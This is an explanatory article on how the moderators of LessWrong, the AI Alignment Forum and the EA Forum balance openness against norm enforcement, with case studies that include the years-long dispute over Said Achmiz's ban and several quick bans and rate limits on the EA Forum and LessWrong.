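# Norm enforcement and openness in online forums for AI safety research

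## Where does AI safety research get discussed, and what can moderators there do?

LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum are public discussion websites where researchers publish and debate much of the work in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from powerful AI systems. Moderators on each site uphold its norms, which are the shared expectations, written or not, about how to take part. Spam is easy to deal with, but it is harder to decide what to do about people who stay for years, criticise often and break few rules, and whom some members value and others find unbearable. Removing such a person may silence criticism that is right, or wrong but useful, while doing nothing may drive away contributors who no longer want to post where that person will reply.

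### The three forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the forum LessWrong in 2009 for readers of the Sequences, his long series of blog posts on how to reason well. The forum's official subject is still rationality, which its moderators define in their guide for new users as reasoning that tends to arrive at true beliefs and good decisions. AI was part of Yudkowsky's plan from the start because he hoped rationality would help people think about it.

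The forum later nearly died out. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, built the version that went live in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page. Users then voted on whether to move to the new platform or let the site become an archive. Moving also meant accepting a new head administrator, Oliver Habryka, who describes the vote in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), posted under the username habryka. Lightcone still runs the site, largely on private donations.

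Lightcone Infrastructure reported in its December 2025 fundraiser that LessWrong had about 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views in 2025, with almost twice as many users as in earlier years. Users published 748 posts in November 2025, and 212 of those came from participants in a month-long writing residency that Lightcone hosted.

The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller and more exclusive site for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. The LessWrong team announced a test version on July 10, 2018 and officially launched the site on October 29, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page. Only members can post there without review. According to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, it had between 50 and 100 members, and working on alignment for a living was not enough to qualify. Everything members post there also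 appears on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Outsiders may submit work, and the administrators promise to decide within three days and to give at least a sentence of explanation if they reject it.

Some people have criticized how the Alignment Forum admits members. In the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator confirmed that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people. Researchers usually get in by writing good alignment posts on LessWrong until members notice them. An unknown researcher who is banned from LessWrong therefore loses both a place to talk and the usual route into the more selective forum.

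The AI Alignment Forum opened with several series of research posts. *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Value Learning*, written and compiled by Rohin Shah of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, deals with how an AI system might learn what people want. Three years later, the forum's administrators still recommended both to newcomers to the field.

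It is difficult to measure how much the two linked sites matter to AI safety. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), called them the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of safety research agendas. In 2023, Rose's team surveyed about 350 people whose work on catastrophic risks it considered promising. Roughly 40 listed LessWrong among their four most important influences, not counting Yudkowsky's own writing, while about 125 listed the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Rose pointed out that the team had picked respondents who were doing well, so the survey could hardly detect people whom the forums had put off. Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted these remarks in a fundraising appeal, which is another reason to read them with some care.

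The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Its users discuss AI safety alongside subjects such as global poverty and animal welfare. The nonprofit Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the site. Users can post, comment and vote without karma, according to the forum's help pages, but a moderator checks each newcomer's first contribution. CEA counted 11,419 logged-in users in 2025, up from 11,318 in 2024. These figures include only account holders, so they can't be compared with LessWrong's millions of visitors.

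Sarah Cheng, who took over the EA Forum's team in August 2024, reported in *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025) that use had fallen steadily since early 2023. CEA has also cut the forum's staff. Cheng left in 2026, and Toby Tremlett took over the site. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), Cheng estimated that CEA was spending the equivalent of just over one and a half full-time employees on the forum. Cheng also wrote that the hands-off management of 2021 no longer suited it: "I no longer trust the community itself to be good at self-correcting."

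### Posts, comments and karma

The sites work in much the same way, and LessWrong and the EA Forum ran on the same code until recently (Etherington, 2026, *EA Forum Update*). A user publishes a post, and others comment below it. Each reply sits under the comment it answers, so a quarrel between two people can fill a large part of the page. Users can share thoughts too rough for a post as personal short posts, which the forums call shortform or quick takes. *Raemon's Shortform* (Raemon, 2017) was set up as an experiment with a page for these, where only the owner can start a thread but anyone can reply.

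Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The votes determine how prominently a text appears and raise or lower its author's karma, a running score for each account. Users with more karma have stronger votes. In the table of vote strengths that jimrandomh and others wrote for LessWrong, an ordinary vote counts for one point, or two from a user with at least 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, which ranges from one point for a new user to 16 for someone with 500,000 karma. At 25,000 karma, a strong vote is worth 10 points, so a single strong downvote can cancel ordinary upvotes from ten newcomers. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page has an identical table.

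EA Forum users have argued about whether weighted voting is fair. One participant in *Vote power should scale with karma* complained that a couple of heavily weighted downvotes can bury a reasonable comment. Another replied that weighted votes help make moderation sustainable, and said they usually agreed with the voters when a post's score fell below zero. Weighted voting saves moderators work by giving established members more say over what others see. This helps against careless newcomers, but is riskier when the target disagrees with the established members.

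Comments also have a second vote, for agreement, which doesn't affect karma. A reader can therefore disagree with a comment and still upvote it because they are glad someone wrote it, though people may not keep the two judgements separate.

### From a downvote to a ban

A sanction is anything moderators do to restrict or penalise a participant, from a warning to a ban. The table below also includes the weaker powers that other users have, because the person affected may feel little difference.

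| Measure | Who applies it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Downvote | Other users | Lowers the text's score and its author's karma |
| Moderator comment | A moderator | Asks someone to change course, with no loss of rights |
| Warning | A moderator | Tells a user that the conduct must stop |
| Rate limit | A moderator or the software | Caps how often a user may post or comment |
| Author-level ban | The author of a post | Stops one user from commenting on that author's posts |
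| Temporary site-wide ban | A moderator | Removes the right to post anywhere on the forum for a set time |
| Permanent site-wide ban | A moderator | Removes that right for good |

The mildest moderator interventions are little more than requests. In one heated LessWrong thread in 2023, a moderator asked two users to wait about an hour between replies and said a "slow mode" button would have been handy. Votes can set off harsher measures. Negative karma, or several downvoted submissions in a row, automatically triggers another review of the user by the LessWrong team.

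EA Forum moderators describe themselves as "pretty light on moderation" in the *Guide to norms on the Forum*. They enforce norms of kindness, relevance and honesty, and may edit or delete texts and suspend their authors. Restrictions apply to the person, so they also cover any second account. The moderators reserve the right to explain a ban publicly even if this weakens the user's anonymity. Anyone can appeal through a form, including on another user's behalf. As of August 2025, the moderators were still working out how to ensure that someone outside their team would review every appeal.

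Much moderation happens before a newcomer's writing appears. LessWrong's moderators read every new user's first post and comment, and they list rejected submissions on a public page, without usernames, so that others can check their decisions. Newcomers who are approved start with a rate limit, which LessWrong set at three comments a day and one post a week.

### The newcomers of 2023

LessWrong tightened much of this gatekeeping in the spring of 2023. Public interest in AI was rising fast, and the forum's traffic had doubled in a year, according to analytics its team shared at the time. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* magazine brought more visitors, some of whom came to accuse regular users of being a doomsday cult.

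In April, LessWrong's team announced stricter standards in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. Its members had noticed that new users seemed to be interested in AI but not particularly attached to the forum's standards of discussion. The team planned, within days, to require a minimum karma for voting and to hide comments from new accounts until a moderator approved them. One moderator compared the forum to a university, which admits students who are still learning but does not admit everyone. The same moderator suggested that people whose first post on AI fell short should read for about 16 hours and think for four more before trying again, and was content to lose those who would not.

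The team had more trouble with criticism. "There's something sketchy about rejecting criticism," they wrote in the announcement, and they named groupthink as an obvious hazard. But much of the criticism the moderators received was careless or repeated arguments members had already discussed at length. In a draft explanation for rejected users, they promised to try not to reject a text merely because they disagreed with it. They advised critics to argue against the reasons for a common belief as well as the belief itself.

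A commenter pressed them to distinguish more clearly between challenging the forum's basic assumptions and asking why nobody can simply unplug a dangerous computer. The commenter welcomed the first but saw the second as different, because members had already spent hundreds of hours answering that question. The distinction is sensible, but newcomers will find it hard to apply because they don't know what the regulars have already discussed. A moderator with a long queue also has to decide quickly whether an objection is old or only resembles an old one.

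Some of those who failed the test objected. In *Issue with AI alignment*, posted on the EA Forum that August, a newcomer argued that a community gains from diverse opinions and wondered how many others had been rejected in the same way. The newcomer added that a personal blog was no substitute, because the point of posting was to get feedback. The complaint does not establish that the moderators were wrong about the submission, but it identifies a harm they cannot easily see, because most people who leave after a rejection never write about it.

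The pressure has since grown, and much of it now comes from AI-generated text. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the amount of new content on LessWrong more than tripled in 2025 and that much of it broke the site's policy on AI writing. Staff rebuilt their tools and cut processing time by about 40 percent. In March 2026, LessWrong began automatically rejecting approved users' posts that a detector scores as machine-written, as it already did for new users. The EA Forum (2026) took a gentler approach in July, when it began automatically labeling posts based on such a score. Moderating this material leaves less time for dealing with difficult people.

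### Dissent, disruption and speed

Dissent is disagreement with a community's prevailing views or methods, offered as a contribution to its discussion. In a well-known example on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* sets out dozens of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, and Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, disputed many of them in a long post. In 2023 a LessWrong moderator recommended that newcomers read both.

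Disruption is conduct that lowers the value of a discussion for others, whatever view it expresses. Someone who pastes one correct objection under twenty unrelated posts is disrupting the forum, and so is someone who does the same with praise. A person can dissent and disrupt at once, sometimes in a single comment. Members who share the critic's doubts tend to notice the dissent, while an author who has to answer the same objection for the fifth time tends to notice the disruption.

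Moderators can impose sanctions through deliberation or at their own discretion. A deliberative sanction follows long discussion, evidence gathering and a chance for the accused to respond. A discretionary sanction comes quickly, on a moderator's own judgement, without a fixed rule or procedure. Either process can lead to any penalty, so a team can debate a mild rate limit for weeks or issue a permanent ban in five minutes. Deliberation takes up the time of very small staffs and prolongs disputes, while acting quickly leaves more room for a wrongful sanction, one that falls on somebody whose participation was worth keeping.

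## What happened in LessWrong's longest moderation dispute?

Said Achmiz commented on LessWrong from 2010 until 2025, and the moderators argued with him about his commenting style for almost eight of those years. He would ask an author to define a term or give an example, often in a single line, and keep pressing if the answer didn't satisfy him. Some members valued this highly, though others dreaded it. The moderators warned him, limited his comments and finally banned him for three years.

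Most of the chronology comes from Habryka's announcement of the ban, which lists the earlier episodes. Zack M. Davis's *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026) covers much of the same history from the other side. Neither writer is neutral, since Habryka made the decision and Davis is a friend of Achmiz's.

### Two warnings

The first warning came in 2017, the year of the relaunch. An author had asked why Double Crux, a method for resolving disagreements taught by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), had never really caught on. Achmiz answered that coming from CFAR counted against it. A moderator named Elizabeth warned him about his tone and suggested softening such claims with a phrase like "I think that", though Davis points out that the comment already began with "My take".

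The discussion continued in private, where Elizabeth, with Habryka's backing, told Achmiz to change his behaviour or face a ban. Achmiz replied that he didn't disagree with anything Elizabeth had said, but that the site wasn't worth the effort of taking such care over wording. The moderators told him to show the same tact in public as he had in that exchange, and said there would be no hard feelings if he preferred to leave. According to Habryka, Achmiz neither changed nor left, and the moderators didn't ban him.

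The next warning resulted from a 2018 quarrel over *Zetetic Explanation*, a post by Benjamin Hoffman (Benquo on LessWrong) about teaching. Achmiz quoted two passages that he thought contradicted each other and added only "Hm." The argument then moved on to whether Hoffman's explanation of yeast would help a reader make good bread or cider. Ben Pace, a moderator, spent hours trying to state Achmiz's position in terms Achmiz would accept.

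A week later Pace issued an official warning. Achmiz would get a second warning, and with it a month's suspension, if another writer had a long exchange with him in which he demanded a lot of explanation and offered little in return. Pace wrote that the culture Achmiz wanted had a place, but not on LessWrong, and promised that the team would build better ways to reward strong criticism.

The moderators remember the effect of this warning differently. Habryka writes that Achmiz's behaviour didn't change, and that the team lacked the energy to pursue the matter again. Raymond Arnold, another moderator, vaguely remembered in 2023 that Achmiz mostly stopped for a couple of years and then resumed. If Arnold is right, a fairly specific warning worked for a while, which makes the case look less hopeless than it does in the announcement. Neither moderator gives a count of comments that would show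 whose memory is correct.

Habryka next tried to persuade Achmiz that his style was bad for the forum, writing about 40 comments over one New Year's Eve and New Year's Day. Habryka says this was six years before the ban, which suggests it happened at the turn of 2020. He mentions no sanction at the end of the exchange.

### The conflict with Duncan Sabien

Duncan Sabien was one of LessWrong's more successful authors, and he too had strong views about how people should argue there. In 2023 he published *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a proposed set of standards, and then *Killing Socrates*, an attack on a style of commenting. Arnold took the second post to be a thinly veiled attempt to turn opinion against Achmiz, who could not answer it because he was banned from commenting on Sabien's posts. But Arnold also thought Sabien was reacting to a real problem, which the moderators had let continue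 because no single comment by Achmiz seemed bad enough to punish.

Arnold decided to deal with both men at once. They were among the users who drew the most complaints, and the team had already spent hundreds of hours on them. Arnold wrote more than 10,000 words on the dispute and expected to spend about 40 hours on it in one week, so that he would never have to again. The post drew 560 comments.

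The verdict allowed each man two more comments. He was then banned from the site until he credibly committed to changing his behaviour, accepted a technical limit on it, or agreed to stop commenting on other people's posts. Arnold acknowledged that both men obeyed concrete instructions, but he thought each was trying to be a good member of a different kind of community from the one the team wanted to build.

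Some users found the decision hard to follow. One asked what either man had done to deserve a ban, since nearly all the drama seemed to come from their conflict with each other. A moderator answered that the quarrel alone might have earned them a week's ban, and that the decision rested mostly on about six years of history. Another user, who came across the verdict only five days later, complained that the team had published it as a comment instead of a post.

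Achmiz ended up with a rate limit of three comments per post per week, for three months. Arnold was less sure what should change for Sabien, but wanted some assurance that he would not start sudden, drawn-out conflicts outside his own posts or delete all his writing from the site, as he had done once before. A participant in the 2025 discussion recalled that Sabien left soon afterwards. (The appendix to Habryka's announcement dates Arnold's comments to 2022, but they discuss the stricter standards that the team announced in April 2023.)

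### Why the moderators held back

Outside the comment sections, Achmiz had helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, and readthesequences.com, which hosts Yudkowsky's Sequences. He also worked on gwern.net, the website of the writer Gwern Branwen. Pace wrote in 2023 that nobody outside Lightcone and Yudkowsky's own institute had done more to keep LessWrong and the Sequences alive.

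Habryka acknowledges that this work let Achmiz stay longer. He thinks a forum should tolerate a person's weaknesses in one area if that lets them contribute in another, and he intends to apply the same principle to others. A user who had written the same comments but built nothing would therefore have been removed sooner.

The moderators also valued some of the criticism. Arnold called most of Achmiz's comments "pretty reasonable and good" and admired his resistance to fashionable ideas, since these sometimes have no merit. Arnold would have preferred to keep these contributions without the protracted arguments, but was willing to accept both. Vaniver, who sits on Lightcone's board, later said the delay occurred because the good and the bad were so closely balanced that the team was ambivalent for a long time.

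Habryka estimated that banning Achmiz properly would itself take at least many dozens of hours, so each year it could seem reasonable to try talking once more. He thought the effort was justified because he believed Achmiz's style had a real chance of killing the site if nobody pushed back.

### The ban of August 2025

According to Habryka, Achmiz behaved better for a few months after the rate limit, then returned to attacking authors who used their moderation tools. In the summer of 2025, an author banned him from commenting on their posts. Achmiz discussed the ban on his own shortform page, where, Habryka writes, he and others called the author a coward. Wei Dai, a prominent longtime user, then argued against such bans in the comments on the 2018 post that had announced them, and another very long thread followed. Habryka dates the episode to July, though Davis quotes parts of the moderation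 debate from June.

Davis sees nothing improper in what Achmiz posted. In one case Achmiz noted that he could no longer reply to a discussion he had been part of, and in another he published a comment that had failed to go through because of a ban he didn't know about. Davis thinks any reasonable person would want to put these things on record. But Habryka saw Achmiz as discouraging authors from exercising a right the site had given them.

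The moderators asked for comments before deciding. Davis passed the request on to Hoffman, the author from the 2018 quarrel, after hearing that the moderators were privately naming that quarrel as a major reason for Hoffman's departure. In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, Hoffman (2025) denied this and suggested that the moderators' clumsy mediation between him and Sabien was a better explanation. But he also wrote that he found Achmiz annoying and his demands for rigour badly prioritised. Habryka quoted that passage in support of the ban, and later acknowledged that Hoffman did not favour one.

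Habryka announced the ban on August 22, 2025, writing that he was "declaring defeat". He argued that Achmiz's habits wore authors down and that no milder measure had worked, and he took personal responsibility for the decision instead of setting up a court. He gave Achmiz two weeks to reply in a dedicated thread and offered to append a statement of about 3,000 words to the announcement. He left the software block off because he trusted Achmiz not to post or vote.

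The first responses were mixed. Vaniver was "sad but weakly supportive". One commenter said they would have banned Achmiz long before and admired the moderators' restraint. Another applauded the process but was uneasy about banning someone for "being annoyingly critical". A third announced that they were leaving the site in protest, and others urged them to stay.

### What the dispute cost

Habryka gives word counts for the four largest threads.

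| Thread | Approximate words | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pace's warning, 2018 | 32,000 | Official warning |
| New Year argument, probably 2019–20 | 35,000 | No recorded sanction |
| Arnold's ruling on Achmiz and Sabien, 2023 | 64,000 | Rate limit for three months |
| Author-level bans, 2025 | 61,000 | Three-year site-wide ban |

Together they come to about 192,000 words, or roughly 13 hours of reading at an ordinary pace. This count excludes the private messages of 2017, the discussion of the ban itself and everything people have written about the ban since.

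The moderators' hours are harder to add up. Habryka says he spent around 100 hours a year on Achmiz for almost all of seven years, which makes 600 to 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work. He later said the announcement took more than 60 hours, some of which may already be in the yearly figure. He also says Arnold's ruling took more than 100 hours, which are presumably additional. All of these are estimates from memory by people explaining why they had lost patience. Even if the estimates are double the true figures, the team spent months of work on one commenter.

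Achmiz replied that moderators had started the giant threads and largely kept them going. The record partly supports him, since Arnold opened the 2023 thread and Habryka wrote some 40 comments in the New Year argument. But the 2025 thread began with Wei Dai's objection, and Achmiz also contributed to the 30,000 words, as he rarely let a point drop either.

### How Achmiz answered

Achmiz's objections to the announcement began with its opening lines, where Habryka describes years of trying to get him to "understand and learn" how to be a good commenter. Achmiz argued that Habryka was treating a disagreement as a failure to grasp the right answer. He said he could just as well claim to have spent seven years trying to teach Habryka to run a forum. Habryka thought that sentence would be perfectly fine, since he had written "by my lights" to mark his view as a personal judgement.

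Achmiz's factual objections are stronger. Habryka wrote in the announcement that Achmiz refused to do much thinking of his own in the 2018 thread after his opening remark. Achmiz counted over a dozen further comments he had made there, almost 6,000 words in all, explaining his reasoning. Davis found that Habryka had praised one of them at the time as "a great comment" that might deserve its own post. Habryka's claim looks wrong, or at least badly overstated.

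Achmiz also denied having defied the moderators. Habryka wrote in his history that the moderators had asked Achmiz to stop implying that authors owed him a reply. Achmiz said the comment Habryka linked made no such request and only announced that moderators would strongly downvote his low-effort comments. That may be true of the comment, but Pace's official warning did describe the behaviour that would get Achmiz suspended. Achmiz also rejected the charge that he had called for authors to face censure, and asked what censure he had supposedly demanded, and from whom.

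He then listed things the team could have tried first, such as a good way for users to ignore one another, separate areas with different standards of rigour, or explicit rules against certain kinds of comment. Habryka answered that the announcement contained such rules. It did, but it also announced the ban, so Achmiz never had a chance to follow them.

### The unlisted question

Achmiz and Habryka also argued over whether Achmiz had driven authors away. On September 2, another user asked for names in a post titled *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away* (Sting, 2025). Sting approved of much about the process, including the detailed reasons and the right of reply, but did not find the quoted comments anywhere near bad enough for a ban. Sting thought that only the claim about departing authors could justify one.

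Habryka copied the question into the comments under his announcement and unlisted the original, so people could reach it only through a direct link. He wanted to avoid "lots of disconnected top-level posts doing relitigation". Sting replied that the site's own guide recommends personal posts for discussing the forum and its community. Unlisting also removed the question from Sting's profile, and Sting would not get notifications of replies to the copy. Habryka said that moderators merge discussions all the time and that he would never have deleted the post. He said the question would probably get more readers in the long run under the announcement, and he offered to bet on it.

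Davis asked why this subject should be treated differently from others, on which users often answer one post with another. Habryka replied that newcomers who haven't read the earlier discussion tend to keep reopening such disputes forever. He had written his long announcement to prevent that, and expected a series of new posts to take another 100 hours of his time. Davis pointed out that nobody was forcing Habryka to reply. Habryka agreed that others were entitled to discuss the ban without him, but feared readers would take his silence as an admission that he was wrong.

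The unlisting seems inconsistent with the announcement, in which Habryka had told users who disagreed that they could write a post about it. Davis later searched the site's data for precedents and sorted 80 unlisted posts with the help of a language model. They included test pages, mathematical appendices and machine-written texts, but no other personal post that moderators had hidden against the wishes of an established human author. This suggests that the unlisting was unusual, but it doesn't refute Habryka's general point about merging, because the search would not have caught discussions merged in other ways.

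### The critique of 2026

Davis had asked at the time whether a full response to the ban would be allowed as a separate post. Habryka thought it probably would be, but said it should mention how much effort the moderators had already put in. The response appeared on LessWrong on May 30, 2026, and was 18,000 words long, about twice the length of the announcement.

Davis did not ask the moderators to lift the ban, which seemed a lost cause. Davis argues that they misdescribed Achmiz's comments and opinions, that author-level bans had already solved whatever problem existed, and that Achmiz's real offence was refusing to protect insiders' feelings and reputations. Davis advises readers to treat LessWrong like Twitter, as useful infrastructure with no claim to intellectual authority. Davis also calls the worry about relitigation a pretext for suppressing dissent. The critique was published on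 LessWrong, which counts against that last charge, though Sting's question had been treated more harshly.

Vaniver replied that the team had not abandoned the forum's founding values but ranked them somewhat differently. His main example was the Royal Society, founded in London in the 1660s to promote scientific work. Its members wanted above all to understand the world, but they also took care over manners and feelings because they needed people to keep coming to meetings and supplying data. Vaniver wrote that Achmiz had heard for years that he should be easier to deal with, and that the team eventually told him to carry on elsewhere.

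Davis had always assumed that the Royal Society succeeded because of the experimental method, but admitted not knowing enough history to judge. Vaniver conceded that he was relying mainly on one historian. They did get closer to the root of the disagreement. Davis wants a community to hold up pure truth-seeking as an ideal, even though nobody can live up to it, and fears that talk of trade-offs becomes an excuse for not trying. Vaniver thinks a forum run on that ideal would work worse, even at finding the truth.

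Anna Salamon, who has run CFAR, had found Achmiz's presence clearly good on balance and would have decided differently about the ban, but opened by affirming that Habryka's team had the right to decide. Davis called this a "loyalty pledge" that no one would write if they were judging the ban on its merits. Salamon answered that who should make a decision is a separate question from what the decision should be, and that keeping the questions separate makes honest disagreement easier.

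Sabien rejected the idea that the dispute was between logic and hurt feelings. He wrote that he had often found Achmiz's comments illogical, and that plenty of other people defended rigour on the forum without causing the same trouble. He also thought it disingenuous to recommend author-level bans while Achmiz and Davis publicly shamed the authors who used them. Davis said this criticism was arguably fair to Achmiz but not to Davis, who supported the feature as a way for people with different tastes to share a site.

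Another participant argued that people have limited time and can reasonably regret reading even accurate criticism. Davis agreed that moderators must filter out some of what people write and that the question was where to set the threshold. But Davis could not take seriously the suggestion that Achmiz fell below it.

One commenter noticed that most replies opposed Davis even though the critique had a positive score, and asked sympathisers to speak up. Another brought up an old argument from a different forum to show that Achmiz could be stubbornly wrong. After being told that it was unfair to criticise him where he could not answer, the commenter withdrew the comment and apologised.

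## What has happened when moderators acted quickly?

Moderators on the EA Forum usually announce a ban in a few sentences. In *Moderator Comments*, Addison, Cheng and colleagues banned one user for six months for apparently controlling four other accounts that had voted on the user's post, and another user for three months for rudeness after an earlier warning had failed. People tend to remember only the quick decisions that went wrong, or that looked wrong to somebody prominent. Disputed cases are therefore a poor guide to how often speed leads to mistakes, but they show the harm a mistake can do and who can get it corrected.

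### The question about killing

Probably in 2024, JP Addison, a forum moderator, banned a user called dstudioscode (spelled dstudiocode in some notices) for a month. The user had submitted a post that ended by asking whether murdering a meat eater should be considered ethical. Addison announced the ban in a thread of moderation notices on the page of Lizka, another moderator, and gave the reason as "content that could be interpreted as promoting violence or illegal activities". The moderators had rejected the post, so other users could not read it, but Addison did not make this clear.

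Richard Ngo and Neel Nanda, two well-known AI safety researchers, appealed the ban. Ngo thought the question was plainly hypothetical and wrote that the moderators might as well ban people for asking whether it is moral to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. Ngo also objected to the words "could be interpreted as", because a writer would have to allow for every reading a stranger might come up with. One critic of the ban later partly withdrew a strongly worded comment after learning more about the removed post.

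Jason, a regular commenter, thought removing the post was defensible but suspending its author was not. Jason argued that moderators should punish someone only if they had given clear notice of how they read the rule, or if a reasonable person would recognise that the post could be read as violent. Several users evidently had not read the post that way.

Addison apologised for the notice, which was rushed and used template language that Addison disliked even while posting it. Colleagues who were not involved in the ban then reconsidered it.

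The two moderators and one moderation adviser on the panel agreed that the forum needed some norm against advocating serious harm or crime, but they split over whether the post had broken it. The reviewer who wrote up the decision thought the post was acceptable because it did not call on anyone to act. The other two thought its philosophical framing made no difference, but they disagreed about whether the post warranted a temporary ban or only a warning.

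The reviewers agreed more easily about the user's record. dstudioscode's karma was −38 after 8 posts and 30 comments. The user had once published five weak posts in eight days and had repeatedly submitted similar material, most recently from a second account. When a staff member asked about that account, dstudioscode suggested that the same post might have appeared twice because the topic was popular. The reviewers were more than 99 percent sure that both accounts belonged to the same person. Addison had not mentioned any of this, although the reviewers wrote that similar reasoning had gone into the original decision.

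The panel replaced the ban with a warning and a three-week rate limit of one comment every three days and one post a week. The limit would end on the day the ban would have ended, so the review must have finished about a week after the ban began. The reviewer who wrote up the review called Addison's notice a mistake but was not sure that the ban was one. The panel overruled the ban mainly because its members had spent much longer on the case and trusted their own judgement more.

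The same reviewer wrote that this much effort "would not be tenable" for most decisions about new users or users in poor standing, and that the panel had made the effort here because established members had raised serious points. A newcomer who wrote the same post but had no prominent defenders would probably have served the whole month.

Ngo welcomed the switch to a rate limit but still thought the norm was harmful. It covered both advocacy and "materials that may be easily perceived as such". Ngo expected this to have a chilling effect, with people keeping quiet for fear of punishment even though nobody had punished them. Ngo quoted the philosopher Peter Singer's claim that a newborn's life is worth less than a pig's, and asked whether the moderators would ban someone for asking if that view made it acceptable to kill a baby to save a dog. The panel had also voted two to one against reprinting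 the removed post, which Ngo thought treated words as dangerous in themselves.

Other users defended a firm line. One argued that the forum could not allow questions about murdering every real group of people, and that moderators who had to choose which groups were acceptable would be more likely to suppress particular views. In that user's view, a flat prohibition would be easier to apply fairly, and philosophers could still ask about leaving someone to drown. Another user asked about the death penalty, since effective altruists have long discussed criminal justice reform. NickLaing thought people should have such conversations in person or in more specialised places, and worried about hostile press coverage, lost funding and newcomers' first impressions.

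Ngo replied that conversations like this had created effective altruism. Its early members could not have known which uncomfortable ideas would matter, and if the rest of society had moderated their discussions, they might have lost the idea of impartiality between species. Ngo feared that the forum would now suppress whatever correction the movement needed next.

The forum's norm is much vaguer than a flat prohibition, which might well be fairer than case-by-case judgement. Three people reviewed the post carefully and could not agree on whether it broke the norm, so its author could hardly have known beforehand. Even people who would rather not see the question on the forum therefore have reason to accept Ngo's complaint about the wording.

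### A false accusation and a doubtful ban

Moderators can correct errors of fact more easily than errors of judgement. Lizka banned a user called Vee for a year because Vee's writing seemed to be largely AI-generated. Detection tools gave the texts different scores, but Lizka thought the suspicion was strong enough to act on. The forum was dealing with a growing number of bots, and waiting for near-certainty would have done too much harm. Addison later lifted the ban, explained that the moderators were new to such tools, and apologised.

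The retraction was three sentences long. Once the moderators saw that they had the facts wrong, there was little left to argue about, whereas the dstudioscode panel could still disagree after examining the same post together. The quick correction was some consolation to Vee, who had still been publicly accused of passing off a machine's work as their own.

Will Aldred, another moderator, banned a user named Eugenics-Adjacent for six months for trolling and for posting flamebait, material meant to provoke an angry response. The user had mostly argued against what they saw as groupthink in effective altruism, and Aldred admitted to "a twinge" of worry about making the forum more like an echo chamber. But Aldred wrote that most internet spaces end up overrun by behaviour like the user's, and that the moderators were committed to preventing that. Addison and colleagues include the ban notice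 among their moderation decisions.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the user was a troll who had found a convenient theme or a rude critic. Aldred at least publicly named the risk, which gave readers who knew the user's posts a chance to disagree.

### LessWrong's rate limits of April 2024

Around the start of April 2024, LessWrong's moderators put rate limits on more than a dozen users, mostly for three weeks, as far as the users could tell. Gerald Monroe, one of them, published a post in which he listed the others and tried to work out what they had done.

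The list included many people who feared that AI would end in catastrophe, although Monroe had expected to find that the moderators were targeting people who doubted it. Several users had respectable average karma, and some seemed to have got into trouble over a single unpopular comment. Monroe thought almost everyone on the list was making an honest effort. Monroe complained that the moderators gave no warning, made up rules after the fact and would not point to the offending comments even when asked privately.

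A moderator called kave explained how the team had chosen which users to limit. They were testing a rule that flagged users who had received about five downvotes from people with more than 1,000 karma, on comments whose total score was already negative. Kave and Habryka then reviewed the flagged users and limited about 60 percent of them. Kave did not think the rule had an "amazing track record" so far, and conceded that the team should probably have built a way to tell people why they had been limited.

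The procedure was far quicker than anything in the Achmiz dispute, though two people still reviewed each case. Its weakness was that established members' downvotes determined who was reviewed, so a newcomer who annoyed them was more likely to face review than one who annoyed everybody else.

Habryka defended the limits at length. He cared more about how comments affected the site's discussions than about whether someone was trying hard, and he argued that even comments that do no active harm can make good ones harder to find. He also thought that moderators owed explanations to people who had invested years in LessWrong but relatively little to newcomers. He admitted that the team had fallen short of that standard by not giving the established users on the list enough opportunity to argue back.

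He also had little faith in individual feedback. After spending many hundreds of hours giving it, he had found that it rarely improved a person's comments, especially the second or third time. The exceptions were teenagers and people still learning English. He didn't want a detailed rulebook, because people would go as far as each clear rule allowed. He preferred something like case law, in which earlier disputes guide later decisions.

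Habryka said he tried to set a higher bar for limiting people who disagreed with him. But he was comfortable judging how they reasoned, and thought LessWrong probably wasn't the right place for people who argued from authority or disliked speaking in probabilities. Monroe's list is weak evidence in his favour, since it showed no simple pattern of opinion. But method and opinion are hard to separate. A specialist from a field where people rarely put numbers on their beliefs could fail Habryka's test and still be right about the subject. Another participant thought LessWrong had too few people who were wrong in intelligent ways, and that without them members never debate some of their shared assumptions.

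Habryka and Monroe also disagreed about whether there had been a warning. Habryka produced messages from April 2023 in which moderators told Monroe that most people did not seem to find Monroe's comments helpful enough. Monroe had almost 1,000 karma by then, but had needed nearly 900 comments to get it. The moderators had already limited Monroe to one contribution a day and written that "the rate limit is your warning". Monroe called the messages vague and objected that the punishment had come before the warning. An onlooker who had asked for evidence found the messages convincing. Monroe still said they had not made it clear that the moderators thought the comments did the site more harm than good.

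Others on the list reacted differently. One blamed a bad April Fools' joke, apologised and did not contest the limit. Another wrote that self-censorship did not suit them and that they would rather leave if the site required it. A participant who had been limited after joining a similar thread a year earlier, and had since stopped taking part, warned others not to complain at all. They compared the discussion to a campaign in which the Chinese Communist Party invited criticism and then purged the critics.

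That is direct testimony of a chilling effect, but from one person with a grievance. The moderators thought rate limits reduced such fears because people could still object in public, as Monroe had just done. They also found rate limits much easier to reverse than bans, which tended to escalate into sharp disagreements.

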